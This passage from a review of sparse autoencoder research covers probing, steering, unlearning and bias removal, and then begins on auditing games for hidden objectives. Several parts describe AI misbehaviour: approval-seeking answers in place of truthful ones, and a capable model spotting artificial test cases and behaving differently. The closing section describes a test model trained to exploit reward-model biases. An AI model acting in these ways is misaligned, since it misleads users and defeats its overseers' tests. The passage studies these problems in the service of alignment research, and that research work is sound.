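In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such conditions. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear probe to them with logistic regression, the usual method. The baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

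The researchers used what they called the "quiver of arrows" test to measure what SAEs would add for someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they chose the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. This corresponds to comparing "both" with "best baseline" in the invented audit above.

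With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because validation scores are noisy, and the method that looks best may have scored well by chance. SAEs were not expected to do well in this setting, and the researchers were mainly interested in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Average result |
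|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels are wrong | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts differ in kind, for example in language | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

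The last two conditions required a direct comparison between methods, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose one.

In one of the eight covariate-shift datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent for this phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. Its label was accurate for English text, but the latent was narrower than the concept the researchers wanted to detect.

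They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much SAE research in that period aimed for more accurate reconstructions with a given number of active latents, but those improvements had not clearly helped with detection.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested far more concepts than the DeepMind team, but they did not confirm its results independently. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, and the main results of both come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs, which makes it somewhat less likely that a fault in one set of SAEs explains them. Their design may have slightly favoured the baselines. They chose layer 20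 because the baselines did best there, but some concepts might have a clean latent only at another layer. Their procedure also picks one method for each dataset, so it would miss any benefit from averaging the predictions of two methods that make different mistakes.

Smith and colleagues cite work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* found that SAE latents detected jailbreaks less well than linear probes on raw activations in all four models tested, which had between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters. Wider SAEs and more flexible classifiers did not remove the gap. The paper's explanation is that an SAE learns to reproduce the largest variations in the activations and so drops small ones, some of which carry information about safety. That would also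 account for the loss in DeepMind's reconstruction experiment. The paper proposes detecting jailbreaks with raw activations and using the latents only to explain what the detector found.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the problem of long prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported more favourable results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, comparing logistic regression on SAE latents with a baseline of logistic regression on raw activations. They tested both methods on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs trained with extra biology text.

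On synthetic test prompts, classifiers built on latents did about as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better. Raw activations had a slight edge on the one test set labelled "human". The latents did best on a synthetic test set that the researchers had translated into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The DeepMind team later hoped to find this kind of OOD advantage but did not. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their own results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. They also called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable where accuracy matters most.

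The Anthropic team's results depended on how they combined the activations for all the tokens in a long prompt into one classification. The simplest approach is to use only the last token. The team instead used max-pooling, which takes the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt, and this put the latents ahead on the synthetic data. They also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each number in the vector.

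Kantamneni and colleagues objected that this puts the baseline at a disadvantage. A latent's strength already measures one direction, so its highest value is meaningful, whereas a single number in an activation vector usually has no meaning on its own. In the following invented example, a concept is present when the first number is larger than the second.

| | First number | Second number | First minus second |
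|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Highest value of each number | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The concept is clearly present at token 1, but max-pooling the raw numbers erases it. Measuring the concept at each token and then taking the maximum would give 2.

To make a fairer baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes with two learned directions, one that determines how much weight each token gets and one that detects the concept. When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against baselines that still used only the last token. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, and the baselines included the new probes, the figure fell to 8.7%. More than half the apparent gain had come from reading the whole prompt, which doesn't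 require an SAE.

*Speculative Probing* (2026) illustrates how much the handling of long texts can matter. The task was to identify which long documents contained personal data, which the researchers had inserted into half of them. A small neural network that read one pooled vector per document classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly. Two detectors that took account of individual positions classified all of them correctly, with far fewer trained weights. None of the three methods used an SAE. Comparing an SAE only with the first network could easily have suggested a large advantage for the SAE.

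This weakens the Anthropic result but does not overturn it. Anthropic's dataset was not public, so Kantamneni and colleagues could not rerun the comparison with a better baseline, and they acknowledged that it might be one of the few datasets on which SAEs do win. But another Anthropic experiment is evidence against the idea that the latents had isolated the relevant concept. A classifier trained only on the residual, the part of each activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activations. Anthropic's researchers suggested that this may be because the sparsity penalty makes each latent's strength slightly too low, which leaves a faint copy of every concept in the residual.

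### Personal data at Rakuten

The best case for SAE probes is a working product described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The system finds personal data in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company, so that the data can be removed before further processing. It had to mark the exact tokens that make up a name, address, phone number or email address, in English and Japanese. It also had to miss very little and be cheap enough to run on every message. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train it on messages written by a language model instead of real ones.

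The detector uses activations from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that processes each message alongside the main model. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations from the middle of this copy and tried several kinds of classifier on those latents. The baselines were classifiers on the raw activations, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token) and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task.

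The SAE probes found more of the personal data than the raw-activation and attention probes, and their lead was largest on real messages. They matched DeBERTa when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, but DeBERTa did better when covering at least half of them was enough. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model.

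Some of the benefits that Goodfire reports would come with any good probe. It reports that its detector costs 10 to 500 times less than prompting a large model for equal performance, but notes that raw-activation probes on the same small model would save as much. It also compared its SAE probe with asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, was 96%, compared with 51% for the prompted model. This is good evidence that the model's activations contain information that prompting fails to bring out, but it doesn't compare SAEs with other ways of reading activations.

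Compared with DeBERTa, the SAE either did not improve accuracy or reduced it, depending on the measure. Goodfire argues for using it anyway because it is more flexible. To detect something new, a company would have to retrain a fine-tuned model or run a second one, but it can add another probe to the same activations with very little extra computation. Ordinary probes also have this advantage, so the reasons to prefer the SAE are its better performance on real messages and its latents, which people can inspect. Goodfire said its early checks found the latents very interpretable, but it did not publish the results.

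Goodfire's results are also hard to attribute to weak baselines. Goodfire built many of its classifiers from decision trees, which split on one number at a time and therefore suit latents better than raw activations, for the same reason that max-pooling does. But it also tried logistic regression and searched extensively for good attention probes, which don't have this weakness. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability products, and it ran the comparison on customer data that outsiders cannot check.

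Goodfire was surprised by this result and offered several explanations. Its move from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than those in earlier studies. Its SAE had eight times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, while earlier work mostly used 32 times as many. A larger dictionary tends to split a concept among several latents, which makes the concept harder to learn from few examples. Earlier tests also classified whole prompts instead of tokens and used mainly English. The difference in language has some direct support as an explanation, because on data like the training set, Goodfire's SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone.

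In Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, attributed much of the success at Rakuten to noisy data. She said that Goodfire had first tried SAE probes for many detection tasks, including hallucinations and harmful intent, but that probes on raw activations had done better in many cases and SAE probes had shown no advantage with good datasets. Since Goodfire has an incentive to promote its SAE work, this is fairly convincing evidence that Rakuten was an exception. It is less clear whether noise is the right explanation. Goodfire found that SAE probes were more robust when it corrupted some of the training labels, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit on average.

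### Would a perfect SAE do better?

All these experiments count against SAEs only if a good SAE should have won, and there are reasons to doubt it should have. A linear probe with the same weights as a latent's encoder would rank the prompts that activate the latent in the same order. So apart from the encoder's cut-off at zero, each latent is a linear probe that training could have chosen. Several latents together can do things that no linear probe can. For example, two latents that point in opposite directions can detect a concept that is present at both extremes of a scale but not in the middle. But a linear probe already detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so this extra flexibility could improve detection very little.

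The main way an SAE might help is therefore by limiting the wrong patterns a probe can learn. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training examples: noise, which holds only for those examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data from the same source but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. With several thousand examples, noise was not a problem for either kind of probe, so a sparse probe could do better out of distribution only if it was better at separating the true signal from spurious correlations. It is not obvious why it would be. A sparse probe uses latents that separate the training examples, and a latent for an irrelevant formatting quirk can do that just as well as a latent for danger.

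The DeepMind team suggested four reasons for their result and guessed that a mixture of them was at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. It may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, though it is then odd that a linear probe generalises so well.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's latents capture the component concepts only roughly.
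- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent spurious correlations as clearly as the true signal.

Better SAEs could fix rough or missing latents, but they won't help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of latents. That would be a more basic limit on using SAEs for detection.

Nanda had written that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better. Marks, in reply, doubted that even a perfect SAE would necessarily make a better classifier. He thought the experiment had really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and he considered the arguments for that fairly weak from the start.

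Marks's argument is persuasive about the sparse probes, but it doesn't cover the reconstruction experiment. A perfect SAE would reproduce each activation vector exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstruction would lose nothing. With the actual SAE, the probe's score fell by 0.048 out of distribution. Chat data also improved the results, and a better-suited SAE would not have helped if using few latents were the whole problem. At least part of the shortfall was therefore due to the SAEs themselves, though nobody has shown that removing that part would put sparse probes ahead.

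Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He thinks this could help most when no available data separate the right concept from a wrong one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is reporting what it takes to be true or what it expects the user to believe. If the two agree in every labelled example, a probe can't learn the difference, but a person who saw separate latents for them might choose the right one. Another commenter doubted this would come up often, since a developer who put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability could probably find examples that separate the two.

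Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using language models instead of the person. For three datasets on which SAE probes had transferred badly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight most useful latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that the third needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop the unfamiliar prompts had caused. For "living room", o1 correctly ranked the living-room latent first and one for scientific equipment last, but the living-room latent still did not respond to French.

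## Steering models and removing unwanted concepts

In the main comparison of steering methods, a well-written prompt worked far better than an SAE. Later work has narrowed the gap by choosing latents more carefully, but prompting still works better. Linear probes also usually beat SAEs at detecting concepts, but that did not rule out SAEs being useful for steering. Detection only requires reading a model's activations, while steering requires changing them, and a direction that is good for one can be poor for the other.

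### How to steer with a latent

To steer a model towards baseball, for example, a researcher picks a latent labelled "baseball" and a strength α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used, which repeats these steps for every token:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation vector x.
2. Encode x into the list of strengths h, decode h into the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error e = x − x̂.
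3. Replace the chosen latent's strength, h_j, with α and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the edited list, add e back, and let the model continue from the result.

Adding the error back preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder only adds up directions, everything except the edit cancels out:

x_new = x + (α − h_j) d_j

Here d_j is the latent's direction. In the worked example near the start, x was (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), and the travel-writing latent had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 2.0. Setting its strength to 0 gives (0, 0, 1.0), which leaves only the part that marks a question. Setting it to 10 gives (6.0, 8.0, 1.0).

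Researchers call this clamping. The simpler method described earlier adds the same multiple of d_j at every token. It doesn't require the encoder, so the SAE contributes only the choice of d_j. Clamping can make more use of the SAE when the aim is to suppress a concept, because the encoder can detect the tokens where the latent is active. The researcher can then intervene only on those tokens and leave the rest of the text unaffected.

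### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists automatic labels for the Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to match it. For the methods that need training data, they collected 72 responses that included the concept and 72 that did not.

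They then gave the steered models ten everyday instructions per concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and method, and scored the responses to the other five. A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which is zero if any of them is zero.

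Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring, and two of their examples show how it works. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma 2 9B correctly answered that the French for "good evening" is "bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a total of 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so the total was 0.

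| Method | What it does | Average score (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a prompt written by another language model before the instruction | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
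| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Averages activations with and without the concept and subtracts | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Uses the labelled latent's direction | 0.165 | 50% |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's weights as a direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

An output that scores at least 1 on all three criteria has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE outputs scored above zero overall. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on the 9B model, so more than half of the prompted outputs must have scored above zero.

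SAEs steered models better than linear probes and several other methods did. They trailed difference in means by a fairly small margin, especially in the later layer of the 9B model (0.140 against 0.158). The gap to prompting and fine-tuning, which don't involve interpreting the model, was much larger. By Marks's reasoning about baselines, this larger gap counts against steering through activations in general more than against SAEs in particular.

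Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the same concepts. Difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and the labelled latents 0.695. When the researchers instead picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the SAE's AUROC rose to 0.917, but its steering score fell to 0.157. The probe also detected concepts very well but steered poorly. Choosing a latent by how well it detects a concept is therefore an unreliable way to find one that steers the model toward that concept.

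The design also put the SAE method at a disadvantage when a label on Neuronpedia was wrong. The method would then push the model towards something else, while the other methods learned from examples of what the label described. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor results were partly due to the quality of the labels. Their result is a fair estimate of what a user can expect from published labels, but not an upper limit on what SAEs can do.

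### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many of the latents AxBench used were unsuited to steering. They distinguished latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the output. To find the output latents, they listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction favours most. They then gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," turned the latent up strongly, and checked whether any of those tokens became a likely next token. Each latent's output score is roughly the probability of the most likely token on its list.

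For example, one latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model completed "She saw a" as a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair". Input latents were most common in the first half of the model, and output latents were most common in the last third. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score.

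The researchers then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it came from the filter. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise over the published score appeared in the rerun before they removed any latents. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain that increase. The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 but raised it by only about a fifth at layer 31.

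The comparison with LoRA and prompting is also uneven, because the filtered SAE scores cover only the latents that passed, while the published LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts. In a separate sample, even a threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of latents. The SAE doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent fails the test, and the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. Even so, the filtered scores are only about half of what prompting achieved.

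### Does a more interpretable SAE steer better?

Researchers had hoped that latents people could understand would also give better control over models. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025) by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted which new passages would activate its latents, and its steering performance by the AxBench method.

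Interpretability and steering performance had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and may have disappeared among those with hundreds of latents active on each token.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents for steering by increasing one at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Latents that caused a large change in either direction steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen with Arad and colleagues' output score. Some of this gain may come from the selection procedure, since Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents and kept the best group for each SAE. Among the selected latents, the correlation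 between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. A more interpretable SAE is therefore only slightly more likely to steer well, and perhaps no more likely once someone has selected the effective latents.

One reason may be that a latent's effect depends on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many prompts and compared how its output changed. They expected a latent for a fact, such as something about Paris, to affect similar words each time. But a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should affect a different word in every prompt, even if it always performs the same function. Few latents of either sort had a consistent effect in one direction, although those for facts behaved more regularly. A latent can therefore have a correct label and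 a real causal role without being useful for steering. This evidence is indirect because the experiment removed latents, while most steering increases their activation.

### A reply with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen presented their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that the automatic labels were the problem and replaced them with tags that people had given to posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

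| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic labels of latents | The same labels, if the latent passes a filter | Tags from Stack Exchange |
| How they chose latents | By label | By label, then by effect on output | By match with tagged posts, then by effect on output |
| Labelled examples used for the SAE | None | None | Yes |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B; also Llama 3.1 8B, without success |
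| Metric | Harmonic mean of three ratings | The same | The same |
| Best SAE result | Well below LoRA | Closer to LoRA | About equal to LoRA's published score on several forums |
| Does prompting still win? | Yes | Yes, on published scores | Yes, in a new test |

They also used sparser SAEs, different layers and more instructions, though sparsity made little difference when they tested it separately. They chose a strength for each latent and said AxBench had used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for each concept, so choosing strengths individually probably explains little of the improvement.

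Better labels explain only part of the gain. Latents selected by the new method steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. This held even without the output-score filter, which surprised the researchers, because a latent can be active on posts about baseball without being able to make a model write about it. SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must be in following the instruction and writing fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage". The judge sometimes underrated the SAE, giving no credit for the concept when a "Spain" latent made the model write in Spanish or a "cavalry" latent made it write about a horse.

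The claim to match LoRA needs more caution, because the LoRA scores came from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on the AxBench labels, probably because concepts such as "baseball" are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The method also needs labelled examples, and avoiding that need is one of the main advantages of SAEs. A difference in means computed from the same tagged posts would have been the natural baseline, but Jørgensen and Hansen relied on AxBench's published baselines. They therefore showed that SAEs can steer much better than AxBench's results suggested, but not that SAEs beat a simple method given the same data.

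Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) did make that kind of comparison in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They found the latents that differed most between examples of wanted and unwanted outputs, and combined those latents' directions. They also added latents with similar directions, on the theory that an SAE often splits one concept among several latents. In Llama 2 7B, steering with a difference in means made the output less toxic in 67.9% of cases, compared with 71.4% for a probe direction and 85.3% for the best SAE method. SAEs were also better for controlling sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B their lead was smaller, and on a third task, about conflicts in the model's knowledge, they did about as well as the difference in means.

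This is better evidence for SAEs than a comparison with scores from another paper. But when Liu and colleagues studied how many latents to use, they tried between 100 and 1,500 at once, and nobody is likely to read that many labels before steering. The SAE seems to help by filtering noise out of an averaged direction, which doesn't depend on people understanding the latents. Liu and colleagues also compared eight SAE variants with only two other steering methods, neither of which was prompting.

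Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. It is a fair baseline for someone who wants a poem about baseball, since asking for one takes almost no effort. Steering could still be worthwhile where prompts fail. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, and an instruction may also be a poor way to stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. The strongest practical argument for steering rests on such cases, which AxBench, the main benchmark, did not cover.

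### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering can also suppress a model's knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models unlearn biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 44% correctly, but guessing among the four options would get 25%. To filter out guesses, they kept only the 172 questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

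In a first experiment, the researchers used a latent that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, and tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. When they clamped it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model became equally confident in a wrong answer, while its predictions on ordinary web text hardly changed. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the answer options, but this number ranged from 2 to 24 for other questions and latents.

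Setting the latent to zero failed, which weakens the hope that researchers could remove a concept by deleting its latent. The model evidently still had enough information to answer without it. Clamping the latent to a negative value pushes the activations to values they would not normally take, but it doesn't delete the information either.

For the main test, the researchers chose latents that were often active on hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped 10, 20 or 50 of them at a time in Gemma 2 2B. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on other text. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. Clamping SAE latents worsened answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing more than RMU did, but worsened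 the prediction of web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs had similar or larger side effects overall, and that SAE training or the method of intervention would have to change a lot for this approach to succeed.

They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by using the original latents to decide when to intervene but pushing the activations in random directions. Random directions worked much worse than the original ones in Gemma 2 2B, but about as well in the older Gemma 2B. This suggests that the latents in Gemma 2B were acting mainly as detectors, and that almost any large disturbance would have made the model fail. If so, an ordinary linear probe might have worked just as well as a detector.

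Clamping also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can turn the clamping off, so it is useful only if a company controls access to the model. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning (2025)* reports that a modified form of clamping preserves harmless knowledge better than both the earlier SAE method and RMU. If that result holds up, SAEs have an advantage over one fine-tuning method.

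### Keeping regular expressions out of code

SAEs have succeeded against other suppression methods in at least one narrow case. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs could stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it generated code. Wu and colleagues cite this result as an exception to the mixed record of SAE steering and call it Pareto-optimal, meaning that no method in the comparison suppressed the expressions more effectively without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

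The task suits an SAE unusually well. A regular expression looks very different from the surrounding code, so a latent could detect it precisely, and an edit applied only where the latent is active would leave the rest of the program unchanged. It is also a real task that a programmer could describe without mentioning latents. But it involves one easily recognised pattern, and Nanda has said of SAEs in general that the few successes he knew of outside discovery felt "niche and contrived".

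### SHIFT and the biased classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that uses SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted concept. The paper demonstrated it on a classifier that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise gender instead of profession, and the labels would not reveal the mistake.

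The usual remedy is to add biographies of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody can obtain such examples. It starts by estimating how much each latent in the underlying language model, the small Pythia-70M, affects the classifier's score. The basic estimate is the latent's strength multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it. If the score for "nurse" rises by 0.3 for each unit of a latent whose strength is 2, removing the latent should lower the score by about 0.6. The rate can change as the latent gets weaker, so the researchers averaged it over ten points between the latent's full strength and zero.

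A person then looks at the text that activates the most influential latents and decides which ones are irrelevant to predicting profession, in this case those that respond to gender. SHIFT sets these latents to zero, and the researcher can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with them still at zero. The person has to recognise that gender is irrelevant but doesn't need labels that separate it from profession.

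Marks and colleagues tested the classifiers on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

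The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, that the classifier gets right least often. Predictions that ignore gender should match a person's gender about half the time. The original classifier was mostly detecting gender, and got fewer than a quarter of the worst group right. After SHIFT and retraining, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT is designed not to need. It also did better than the concept bottleneck, a method that also needs no balanced data and makes the classifier base its predictions on concepts people can understand.

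These are some of the best numbers for any practical use of SAEs, but a much simpler method turned out to work well too. It deletes the gendered tokens from the biographies, so the classifier has little left to learn gender from. Like SHIFT, it requires someone to realise that gender is the problem, but it doesn't require an SAE or balanced data. The counterfactual contribution of SHIFT on this task is therefore small. (Benchmark scores that others derived from SHIFT are also unreliable, for separate reasons.)

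### When no data isolate the unwanted reasoning

Marks accepted that the simple baseline showed that the task was easier than he had thought, and said this lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he did not think it undermined the reason for developing SHIFT. Deleting words works because gender in a biography is mostly visible in particular words, but it would not work for a shortcut that depends on how a model reasons.

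One example is the difficulty, mentioned earlier, of telling whether a model reports what it takes to be true or what people will approve of. Training can create this problem when people reward the answers they believe are correct. Truthful and approval-seeking answers then earn the same rewards when those people are right, but approval-seeking answers earn more when they are wrong. Developers may find it hard to label cases that would teach a model to be truthful, especially on problems they can't check.

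Marks thinks interpretability matters most for problems like this. He guessed that only about 35% of its expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolate it. In his experiment, he was impressed that someone who knew about the gender shortcut could remove it without labelled examples, not that the shortcut was discovered. Removing a known shortcut also requires much less of an SAE than producing a complete inventory of concepts. Marks has argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already.

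Another commenter objected that developers could probably create the missing data if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability. This is clearly right for the biographies, because finding some male nurses is easier than training SAEs for every layer of a model. It is less clear for approval-seeking. Developers could create cases where they know the truth and the overseers don't, perhaps by giving the overseers less information, but a capable model might recognise that these cases were artificial and behave differently.

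Even if Marks is right that the data will be missing, SHIFT can help only if the SAE has separate latents for what is true and what people will approve of, and if a person can tell them apart. The biography experiment provides little evidence about this, because gender is a familiar concept with obvious examples in the text. A better test would use a shortcut that nobody can remove by deleting words. One team would get an SAE, and another would get the same time and money to create new data. Until the end, neither team would see the labels that separate the shortcut from the intended rule.

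## Finding hidden objectives in test models

The biography experiment began with someone who already knew that gender was the problem. An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers test auditing tools with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to pursue a secret objective and other teams try to discover it. The organisers can limit some teams to talking to the model and let others read its activations or search its training data.

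These games are a fairer test of SAEs than most demonstrations. The organisers know the right answer, so an auditor gets no credit for an explanation of a latent that is merely plausible. The organisers can also run the same audit with other tools for comparison. The games' main weakness is that each person can play a given game only once. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, add that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is almost impossible. Later comparisons have therefore mostly used language models as the auditors.

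### Anthropic's game of March 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective, doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made its answers worse. Reward models predict how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use their scores to train language models. If a reward model has a bias, such as scoring flattery too highly, the language model can learn to exploit it.

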